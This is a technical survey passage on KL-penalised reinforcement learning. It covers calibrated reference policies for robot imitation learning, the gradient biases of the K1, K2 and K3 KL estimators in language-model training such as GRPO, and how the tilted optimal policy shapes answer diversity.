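Rudner and colleagues replaced the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a new value from its similarity to recorded ones. The designer chooses a kernel k(s, s′), which measures how strongly the actions in two states should resemble each other, and a prior mean m(s), which applies when there are no relevant data. Let S be the recorded states, A the recorded actions and K the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded states. The reference policy's mean and covariance are then

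μ0(s) = m(s) + k(s, S) K⁻¹ (A − m(S))

Σ0(s, s′) = k(s, s′) − k(s, S) K⁻¹ k(S, s′)

The paper's second formula has a plus sign where the standard result has a minus. This must be a misprint, because with a plus the policy would be least certain in the states it was trained on, and the paper's plots show the opposite.

Suppose there is one recorded state and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two states, so the variance without data is 1. Practical implementations usually add a small noise variance to the diagonal of K, here 0.01. The variance at distance d from the recorded state is then 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01.

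| Distance from the recorded state | Reference variance | Pull for a gap of 0.3, divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

At the recorded state, the penalty is as strong as with a cloned network whose variance is 0.01. Two units away, the penalty is about a hundred times weaker. The kernel guarantees this behavior, so it doesn't depend on how well a network extrapolates.

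The mean depends on the recorded actions A, but the variance does not. A Gaussian process of this kind therefore predicts the same variance whether the demonstrators always took the same action in a state or were split between two. It corrects the variance in unfamiliar states but cannot represent several modes in familiar ones. If the kernel's prior variance is too large, the penalty may also be too weak to rule out bad actions.

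The resulting algorithm, N-PPAC, uses this reference in an ordinary KL-regularised actor-critic. Rudner and colleagues compared it with other methods on three locomotion tasks, with 15 expert demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and two hand tasks, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The hand tasks rewarded only success. N-PPAC did better than every other method on the locomotion tasks and at least as well on the hand tasks. In door opening, it reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, which avoids fitting an explicit reference, needed about four times as many interactions to do as well.

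The most informative locomotion comparison is with BRAC, because the tested version used the same actor-critic algorithm with a cloned network as its reference. BRAC learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. However, a Gaussian process also predicts different mean actions from a network, so this comparison alone does not show that the variance caused the difference.

A further experiment on door opening isolated the effect of the variance. Every reference policy used the same Gaussian process mean, and only the variance differed. Following that mean directly succeeds about 80% of the time. The learner reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's own variance, but with variances from neural networks, including ensembles and dropout networks, it never exceeded about 20% and eventually got worse. This is the strongest evidence that a badly calibrated variance can ruin training by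 itself, though it comes from a single task.

Neural network references were more competitive on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. With all 15 demonstrations, the ensemble and dropout references both beat the earlier methods, although the Gaussian process did best. With one demonstration, the Gaussian process did as well as with 15, and its lead over the other two grew. The need for a special reference may therefore depend on how much of the relevant state space the demonstrations cover.

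Computing cost depends on the number of recorded steps, because evaluating the reference takes time proportional to the square of that number. For one epoch of training, which evaluates the KL on 1,000 batches, the times were:

| Task | Recorded steps | Cloned network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s |
| HalfCheetah | 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s |
| HalfCheetah | 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s |
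| Door opening | 1,000 | 19.6 s | 23.8 s |
| Door opening | 5,000 | 19.6 s | 33.6 s |

Rudner and colleagues call the increase modest, which is fair for the smaller datasets, but at 15,000 steps an epoch takes almost four times as long. They cite work that scales exact Gaussian processes to more than a million data points, but did not test N-PPAC at that size.

The study's evidence comes from five simulated tasks in which the policy receives joint positions and similar measurements. A standard kernel measures similarity sensibly for such inputs, but it may not for images, because two photographs of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel. The study calls for better models for learning from images.

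### Networks that become less certain away from the data

Watson and colleagues built this property into a neural network, which requires less computation than a Gaussian process. Their network, HetStat, computes a list of features φ(s) and multiplies them by Gaussian random weights. If the weights have covariance Σ, the variance of the output is φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s).

The features come from periodic functions such as sines and cosines. Because sin²x + cos²x = 1, a feature vector made of such pairs has the same length in every state. Before training, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the variance is also the same in every state. Cloning reduces the variance mainly along the demonstrated states' feature vectors. A distant state's feature vector is nearly perpendicular to these, so its variance stays close to the original value. With a finite number of features, this holds only approximately.

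Watson and colleagues needed the property because their method also learns its reward from the clone. The reward is proportional to the difference between the clone's log-density and that of a uniform policy, and this difference should be zero in unfamiliar states. They could not complete the experiment with ordinary networks because the log-densities varied too widely. This supports the warning about unreliable variances, but the log-density entered the reward as well as the penalty in this experiment. In two other imitation algorithms, replacing ordinary policies with HetStat ones made little difference on locomotion tasks.

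In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with ordinary task rewards. Their learner starts as a copy of a HetStat clone and then trains with a reverse KL penalty towards it. In unfamiliar states, the initial variance makes the clone's actions roughly uniform over the allowed range, so the penalty acts much like an entropy bonus. Near the demonstrations, the penalty keeps the learner close to the expert's actions.

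The experiments used 11 simulated manipulation tasks that reward only success, most with 200 demonstrations, and repeated each setting ten times. HetStat clearly outperformed an ordinary network on six tasks. Removing the KL penalty towards the clone caused complete failure on six tasks. On the other five, the clone had a low success rate, so there was little to preserve. Only one task, making coffee, needed both HetStat and the penalty.

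This partly confirms Rudner and colleagues' finding. A cloned network with no special protection can work as a reference, since it showed no clear disadvantage on five tasks. The comparison replaced both the reference and the learner's network, so some of HetStat's advantage may come from the learner. On a can pick-and-place task, HetStat made the actor's loss about 100 times better conditioned, meaning its curvature was much more even across directions. Gradient descent works better on such a loss, whatever the source of the improvement.

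HetStat still requires choosing β. Palenicek and colleagues found that a smaller β helped when the clone was weak but also let the learner lose more of the clone's skill at the start of training.

### Images and large pretrained policies

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to robots controlled from camera images, starting from a large pretrained model called pi-0.5. Applying reinforcement learning to the whole model would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small HetStat policy alongside it and averaged the two policies' actions. The KL penalty keeps the small policy close to its own clone, and the reward comes from that clone, as in Watson and colleagues' method.

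On a simulated threading task, success rose from 14% to 92%. Final success was above 90% on four of six tasks, although the abstract says five. On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, the method was nearly perfect after about 28 minutes of interaction.

A comparison method used the same HetStat network and cloned starting point, but with an ordinary reward and no penalty towards the clone. With averaged actions, it ended at 12% or below on five of the six tasks. Because both the reward and the penalty changed, this result does not show how much the penalty contributed. No version used an ordinary network as its reference. With images, the variance can also only be as good as the encoder that turns pixels into features. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to familiar features, HetStat's variance will be low there too.

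Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, change the clone itself and do not use a KL penalty. They point out that ordinary cloning gives no probability to actions that the demonstrator might take but did not take in the recordings. With a finite set of A actions, they estimate the probability of an action as

(number of times recorded in this state + 1) / (number of visits to this state + A)

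and mix this estimate with the ordinary clone. Suppose there are two actions and the demonstrator always chose the first. The estimate for the second is 1/3 after one visit and about 1% after 100. If this estimate were the reference for a reverse KL penalty, always taking the second action would cost 1.1 nats after one visit and 4.6 after 100. With the ordinary clone, the cost would be infinite in both cases.

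For continuous actions, they train an ensemble on random resamples of the demonstrations and measure how much its members disagree in each recorded state. They then add noise of that size to the recorded actions and train a diffusion policy on the result. The ensemble only has to be accurate in recorded states, so it avoids the extrapolation that caused problems for Rudner and colleagues' ensembles. The method makes the policy wider where demonstrations are sparse, but does not guarantee a wide policy far from them.

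Adding the same noise in every state works less well in theory, because even a little can ruin behaviour in states where the demonstrator's action is well established. In one test, the robot sampled several actions and executed the one with the highest value predicted by a critic trained on 1,000 attempts. It succeeded at lifting an object 59% of the time with ordinary cloning, 62% with noise that ignored the ensemble and 74% with the full method. On a can-moving task, the simpler noise did slightly better than the full method, with 78% success against 75%.

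For language models, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead weights each token's KL term by the pretrained model's certainty, so the learner can explore more freely where that model is unsure. This beat the standard KL penalty in the paper's experiments, but the weights come from the pretrained model's own probabilities and so do not correct its overconfidence. If that model were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar problem, the penalty would still discourage the learner from departing from the mistake.

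## Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

The Gaussian formula has no counterpart for language models. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000^1,000 different answers of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to sum the KL over. An exact sum at each position is possible, but for one answer of 10,000 tokens the trainer has to store 1.5 billion probabilities per policy, or 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Most trainers therefore keep only the probabilities of the tokens the learner sampled and estimate the penalty from those.

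### Three estimators of the same quantity

For a sampled token a, let w = π0(a)/π(a), the reference policy's probability divided by the learner's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of estimating reverse KL from such samples:

K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)²/2

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of reverse KL, so its average over the learner's tokens equals the true KL. But it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the learner gives the token less probability than the reference does. K2 is never negative, but its average only approximates the true KL, and the approximation is close only when the two policies are similar. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. Over the learner's tokens, w averages Σ π(a) × π0(a)/π(a) = 1, so adding w − 1 doesn't change the average. K3 is also never negative, because log w never exceeds w − 1.

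Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of Gaussians with standard deviation 1. The spread below is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate, as a multiple of the true KL:

| Distance between means | True KL (nats) | Spread of K1 | Spread of K2 | Spread of K3 | Bias of K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |

K3 has low noise only while w stays moderate, so it isn't always the best choice. With a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and a learner of (0.999, 0.001), the reverse KL is 0.685 nats. On the rare token, w is 500 and K3 is 493, which raises the standard deviation of K3 to 15.6 nats, compared with 0.22 for K1.

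### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

An estimator is unbiased if its average equals the quantity it estimates. K1 and K3 meet this condition, but training uses the penalty's gradient, not its value. The learner affects the average of an estimator K in two ways, by changing K for each token and by changing which tokens it writes:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π(a)]

The averages are over the learner's tokens. If a trainer adds K to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed data and computes only E[∇K]. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this does to each estimator:

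- The gradient of K1 is ∇log π(a), which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty.
- The gradient of K2 is log(π/π0) ∇log π(a). Its average is exactly the gradient of reverse KL, even though the value of K2 is biased.
- The gradient of K3 is (1 − w) ∇log π(a). Its average is −Σ π0(a) ∇log π(a), which is the gradient of forward KL.

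K3's expected gradient comes entirely from the w − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any number λ would leave K3's average value unchanged but multiply its expected gradient by λ.

GRPO puts K3 in its loss. Its objective names the reverse divergence, but its penalty pulls the learner in the forward direction. In simulations with 100 actions, Tang and Munos found that adding this gradient to a reward led to the optimum for a forward penalty and not to the tilted target. They regard the mismatch as a bug. (They call KL(π0 || π) the "reverse" KL, because it reverses the one they intended to minimise.)

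Zhang and colleagues instead relate K3 to an unnormalised KL, which is the usual KL plus the difference between the total masses of the two distributions. A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so this difference is zero and does not change the correct gradient of a reverse penalty.

The problem does not arise when the samples come from a distribution that training does not change. Amos notes that differentiating either the K1 or K3 estimator of forward KL, using samples from the reference policy, gives the right gradient on average.

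### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose one logit sets the learner's probability p of writing token A, and token B gets 1 − p. The derivative of log π with respect to this logit is 1 − p for token A and −p for token B. With p = 0.8 and a reference of 0.5, w is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and the gradients are:

| Estimator in the loss | If the learner writes A (80%) | If it writes B (20%) | Average |
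|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

A positive gradient lowers p, which here moves the learner towards the reference. The averages for K2 and K3 match the reverse and forward gradients computed earlier for this pair of policies. Other pairs give:

| Learner's probability of A | Reference's probability of A | Reverse KL gradient (K2) | Forward KL gradient (K3) |
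|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

When the learner gives A a probability close to 1, K3 has a much larger average gradient than K2, but nearly all of it comes from the rare samples of B. The gradient of K3 is about 499 when the learner samples B and 0.0005 when it samples A. There is a 37% chance that B never appears in 1,000 samples, and the penalty then has almost no effect.

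When the learner has adopted a token that the reference almost never uses, K3 has a weaker gradient than reverse KL. If the reference probability were one in a trillion, K3's gradient would still be 0.50, whereas the reverse KL gradient would rise to 6.9. GRPO's penalty therefore lacks much of the protection against new behaviour that is a main reason for choosing reverse KL.

The K2 and K3 gradients agree when the policies are close, and Tang and Munos saw this pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty (β = 0.001), the two gradients led to similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, presumably because the learner stayed near its starting point. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, so the two policies started much further apart. The K2 gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while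 the K3 gradient made little progress.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Early systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback, including InstructGPT, subtracted K1 from the reward. When the penalty is in the reward, the trainer treats it as a constant, and the policy-gradient update multiplies it by ∇log π(a). This gives E[K ∇log π(a)], the term of the gradient that differentiating the loss omits. The other term, E[∇K], is zero for K1, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct reverse KL gradient.

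Putting K3 in the reward gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. In the example, this difference is 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078 at p = 0.8 and −0.49 at p = 0.999. Because the difference is negative, the penalty pushes the learner further from the reference, making it even more certain whenever it is already more certain than the reference.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in each of the two placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, with β between 0.05 and 1. Every update used samples from the current learner.

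| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient for one token | At p = 0.8, reference 0.5 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse minus forward KL | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.300 | Stable |

Adding K1 to the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, and some Qwen runs behaved that way. Other Qwen runs became unstable, as did the Llama runs at every β but one. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise in K1's gradient caused the instability.

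They then compared the two stable combinations on two mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. K1 in the reward did better on every test with both models. At β = 0.05 its average relative gains over K3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

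Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient, and a further test supports this explanation. Putting an unbiased estimator in both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the gradient, and K3 used this way also outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

K3 in the loss may have scored lower than reverse KL partly because it was the stronger penalty. At the same β, forward KL can restrain the learner more than reverse KL, and its gradient in the example at p = 0.999 is about 70 times as large. Weaker penalties also tended to score better. Smaller values of β gave better scores in both stable combinations, and training without any penalty did best in a separate code-reasoning experiment with Qwen3-4B. K3 in the loss kept the learner's entropy higher and its forward KL from the starting model lower, which is consistent with a stronger penalty, although Shah and colleagues say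 that these measurements do not directly explain the difference in scores.

### Charging a token for later divergence

A token affects the text that follows it, and so the divergence at later positions. Write ρₜ for the log-ratio log(π/π0) at position t. The gradient of the reverse KL between whole answers is the average of

Σₜ (ρₜ + ρₜ₊₁ + … + ρ_T) ∇log π(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t and T is the last position. This is the sequence-level penalty. Placing K2 in the loss at each position gives the token-level version, the average of

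Σₜ ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ)

Suppose the learner and the reference both begin an answer with "Actually" half the time. Their continuations diverge by 5 nats in total after "Actually" and do not diverge after the alternative opening. The token-level gradient on the opening word's logit is zero because the policies agree at that position. The sequence-level gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, so training makes "Actually" less common.

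K1 in the reward gives the sequence-level gradient when the trainer sums it over the answer. It is equivalent to K2 in the loss for a single token, or if the trainer computes K2 from the log-ratio of the whole answer. They are not equivalent if the trainer computes K2 token by token, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, describes them as equivalent. The gradient of K3 in the loss matches neither version of the reverse penalty. Tang and Munos observe that it isn't the gradient of a forward KL between whole answers either, because the preceding text comes from the learner rather than the reference policy.

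Researchers disagree about which level works better. In the 70B-to-8B experiment, Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster with sequence-level gradients than with the best token-level gradient. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other sampled answers, or dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, reduced noise and sped up learning further. *EMA Policy Gradient* argues for token-level penalties in reasoning and tool use, where texts are long and rewards are reliable.

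Its evidence comes from question answering with a search engine. WARP, a method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, while GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 34.8%. Both used a moving average of the learner as the reference policy, but they are different training methods, so the choice between sequence-level and token-level penalties may explain only part of the gap.

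Noise is one possible explanation for the disagreement. If the log-ratios at different positions were independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 10 over 1,000 tokens and 30 over 10,000. Shah and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, and a sequence-level estimate is less noisy at that length than in long reasoning. No experiment described here compares token-level and sequence-level reverse penalties in training with a reward while keeping everything else the same.

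### Samples from an older policy

The gradients so far assume that the current learner generated the tokens. In practice, trainers often make several updates from one large batch or generate text in parallel with training, so the tokens come from an older version of the learner, πold. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, K3 on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL.

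The standard correction multiplies each token's estimate by u = π(a)/πold(a). Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO applies such a ratio to its reward term but omits it from its KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds the ratio to K3. If the trainer also differentiates the ratio, the gradient becomes

∇(u K3) = u (w − 1 − log w + 1 − w) ∇log π(a) = −u log w ∇log π(a)

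The terms in w cancel, leaving the gradient of K2 multiplied by u. The correction therefore accounts for old samples and also turns the forward gradient into a reverse one. This happens even with fresh samples, for which u equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. If the trainer treats u as a constant, the penalty still gives the forward gradient.

DeepSeek made the change because ordinary K3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that are much less likely under the learner than under the reference. In the example at p = 0.999, the correction reduces the gradient for writing token B from 499 to 6.2. The company reports that the corrected version helps training converge stably, but gives no separate measurement of the effect. It also found that some domains, such as mathematics, did better with a weak penalty or none.

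*EMA Policy Gradient* proposes two other corrected estimators, K3++ and K4, and Yao and colleagues propose a third, k3+, which combines K3's value with K2's gradient. On fresh samples, all three have exactly the same gradient as K2 for every token and differ from it only in value. A developer who needs the right gradient can therefore use K2 and log K1 or K3 separately.

The ratio u corrects for the choice of the current token but not for the earlier tokens in the answer, which πold also generated. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the answer. If each of 1,000 ratios were 1.01, their product would be about 21,000, so a few answers could dominate the batch. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the effect of old samples by training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle with samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the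 loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

The software that generates samples may compute slightly different probabilities from the training software, so DeepSeek takes πold from the generation software. Many generators also exclude the least likely tokens when sampling. DeepSeek applies the same exclusions to the learner during training, so that both policies choose from the same tokens.

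Zhang and colleagues' training method, RPG, uses the weights that each direction of the KL requires and periodically replaces the reference policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on 13,900 mathematics problems and tested it on two sets of competition questions. The table gives the best accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over 32 answers per question. The RPG-REINFORCE variant treats the weights as constants when differentiating.

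| Method | KL penalty | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | K3 without the ratio | 44.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | None | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG | Forward | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG | Reverse | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG-REINFORCE | Forward | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| RPG-REINFORCE | Reverse | 57.8 | 52.1 |

These results do not show how much the missing ratio matters, because RPG also adopts DAPO's problem selection and its penalty for overlong answers, and limits updates differently from GRPO. DAPO beats GRPO by 13 points on AIME24 with no KL penalty, so the other changes clearly have a large effect. Forward KL did better on AIME24 and reverse KL on AIME25, so neither direction was consistently better.

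### Using more of the vocabulary

An estimate based on a single sampled token uses little of the information in the model's next-token probabilities. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) propose a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, which replaces the sampled log-ratio at each position of a sampled text with its exact average over possible next tokens, the KL at that position. This reduces noise but requires probabilities over the full vocabulary.

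*EMA Policy Gradient* offers a cheaper compromise, the top-k estimator. For reverse KL, it works as follows at each position:

1. Take the k tokens that the learner considers most likely and compute their contribution to the KL exactly.
2. Draw one token from the rest of the vocabulary and compute K4 for it.
3. Multiply that estimate by the total probability of the rest of the vocabulary, and add it to the exact part.
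4. Subtract a correction that has a value of zero but a non-zero gradient, equal to the gradient of the top k tokens' total probability.

Without step 4, the value would be right, but the gradient would also push probability from the top k tokens to the others. With step 4, the value and the gradient are both unbiased for any k. For a vocabulary of 150,000 and k = 32, the trainer stores about 4,700 times fewer probabilities than it would for the full vocabulary. For forward KL, the top tokens come from the reference policy and the correction has the opposite sign.

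The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, using the same moving-average reference throughout. Average accuracy over the seven datasets was:

| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| K3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, with the push away from the top tokens kept | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

Removing the sampled token from the forward version barely changed the result, which was 42.2% without it, so most of the benefit came from the exact sum over 32 tokens. K3 in the loss and top-k forward KL have the same expected gradient at each position, at least on fresh samples, so the 7.5-point gap between them suggests that noise limits K3 in addition to the direction of the gradient.

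These results complicate the conclusion of Shah and colleagues that an unbiased reverse KL gradient should be the default. Here the unbiased reverse version did worse than the forward one, and deliberately keeping a bias closed the gap. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes this bias as a form of entropy regularisation and reports that forward KL kept the learner's choices more random than reverse KL for most of training. Extra randomness may be more useful for learning to search than for the mathematics problems Shah and colleagues used.

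### What developers use

Published methods still differ in which estimator they use and where they apply it. According to Amos, DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, uses K3, while the Kimi k1.5 model uses K2 in its update. DeepSeek has since moved to the corrected K3. Amos also describes StableReinforce, a 2026 method from Thinking Machines Lab, which penalises the forward KL from the policy that generated the samples to the learner. It uses K1 by default, which works in that loss because the generating policy stays fixed during the update.

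*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches the estimator to the intended direction, using a loss based on K2 for a reverse penalty towards the reference policy and one based on K3 for a forward penalty. K2 is also useful when the trainer has only a single log-ratio for a whole answer, as in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). The models in that study do not write text from left to right, so they have no simple per-token probabilities. If an answer's log-probability is 20 nats higher under the reference, K3 contains the term e²⁰, or about 485 million, while K2 is 200. In the study's Sudoku test, learning was stable with K2 but not with K1 or K3.

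*What Broke & Why* recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries include the corrected K3. Shah and colleagues list the settings that do this with K1 in three popular libraries, veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. The guide also advises developers to record the estimator and its placement for every training run, because "GRPO" and a value of β do not determine which penalty a run used.

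## Which policy the objective selects, and why it loses diversity

A trained model can give little variety in its answers for two reasons. The best policy under the penalised objective may itself concentrate on a few answers, or training may drop answers that the best policy would keep. Telling these apart requires a formula for the best policy.

### The tilted target

Take a single prompt and treat a whole answer y as one action with reward r(y). With a reverse penalty, the objective is

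J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π0(y)]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier c, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log [π(y)/π0(y)] + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the tilted target:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

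The same formula holds in each state of a multi-step task, with r replaced by the best return attainable after each action, net of later penalties.

Solving the formula for the reward instead gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π0:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Since log Z does not depend on the learner, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted target π*. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this also holds when the learner can represent only some policies, so the best of those policies is the one with the lowest reverse KL to π*.

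### Distance from the reference and distance from the target

The identity contains a different divergence from the penalty. The designer chooses KL(π || π0), while KL(π || π*) follows from the algebra. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0, a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and β = 1, the target is (0.731, 0.269) and β log Z is 0.620:

| Learner | KL to the reference | KL to the target | Objective |
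|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.120 | 0.500 |
| (0.731, 0.269) | 0.111 | 0 | 0.620 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | 0.013 | 0.607 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 0.267 | 0.353 |

As the learner moves from the reference policy to the optimal one, its divergence from the reference rises and its divergence from the optimum falls. Training logs usually record only the divergence from the reference, which does not measure how close the learner is to the optimum.

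Confusing the penalty with the fit also leads to mistakes about diversity. Reverse KL is mode-seeking when a learner cannot match the distribution it is fitting, which here is π*, not π0. The penalty towards π0 affects diversity by helping to determine π*, so reversing the penalty changes the target. AWAC instead reverses the KL used for the fit, which keeps the target and changes how the learner approaches it.

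### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted target π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the original model π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training is then variational inference, and J/β is a lower bound on log Z, the log-probability of the evidence.

Korbak and colleagues argue that their interpretation explains the purpose of the penalty. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. They consider this undesirable even if that answer really is the best one, partly because a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. Their interpretation also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. For example, if some answers are unacceptable, a developer can sample from π0 and discard them, without further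 training.

One weakness is that Bayes' rule does not determine how much the evidence should count. The designer decides this by choosing β. At β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 becomes about 22,000 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 0 that was equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives little guidance on such settings. If a reward model overrates a bad answer, that error also counts as evidence in the posterior.

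A more basic disagreement is whether a language model should preserve a distribution at all. The identity holds either way, so it doesn't resolve this. If the model is choosing an action, it only needs to give the best one, and a designer who wants ten different answers can reward diversity directly. The penalty is then just a practical way to keep the model exploring and to keep it near texts on which the reward model is accurate. The Bayesian view is more natural if the original model is valuable in itself, for instance as a predictor of human text, and the reward only selects part of what it can do.

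Korbak and colleagues also say that their account does not yet explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of KL(π || π0) during training on human feedback. The tilted target offers a partial explanation. If rewards under π0 are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This explains the observation only if the policies during training resemble tilted targets with gradually falling β.

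### The optimum under a forward penalty

With a forward penalty, the part of the objective that depends on the learner is Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π0(y) log π(y). Setting its derivative equal to λ, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives r(y) + β π0(y)/π(y) = λ. This rearranges to the formula given earlier:

π(y) = β π0(y) / (λ − r(y))

In the two-action example, the worse action has these probabilities at the optimum:

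| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

Under the forward penalty, the probability of a bad answer falls only in proportion to β, so the policy keeps both variety and mistakes.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the forward optimum may use an answer that π0 never gives if its reward is higher than that of every answer π0 does give. Suppose the reference always takes an action with reward 0 and never takes one with reward 1. At β = 0.1, the forward optimum takes the action with reward 1 90% of the time. A reverse penalty would rule that action out.

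It is tempting to assume that a forward penalty makes training behave like a forward KL fit to some target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target produces the same gradient unless the reward is constant. The reason is visible in a softmax policy with one logit per answer. Gradient ascent on the forward-penalised objective changes each logit in proportion to

π(y)(r(y) − r̄) + β(π0(y) − π(y))

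where r̄ is the learner's average reward. Fitting a target h with forward KL changes each logit in proportion to h(y) − π(y). The two agree, up to the factor β, if

h(y) = π0(y) + π(y)(r(y) − r̄)/β

This h depends on π, so it changes as the learner trains. In the two-action example at β = 1, h is (0.75, 0.25) when training starts from the reference and (0.707, 0.293) when it finishes. At β = 0.1, h starts at (3, −2), which is not a probability distribution.

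A forward KL penalty therefore does not necessarily cover modes, even though forward KL is known for doing so. Fitting the policy to the tilted target π* with forward KL would mean training it to imitate answers sampled from π*, which are usually hard to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods such as STaR and RAFT, which fine-tune a model on its own high-reward answers, approximate this training.

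### Small reward gaps and unequal starting probabilities

Z cancels when one compares two answers under the tilted target:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

GX-Chen and colleagues use this ratio to argue that common settings make the optimal policy lack diversity. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely to give the higher-reward answer. When the reward comes from a learned model, a gap of 0.1 may be noise, yet the optimal policy will still almost never give the lower-scoring answer.

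If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference at every β. In one of the paper's simulations, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training. A forward penalty also preserves this ratio, because equal rewards give equal values of λ − r(y).

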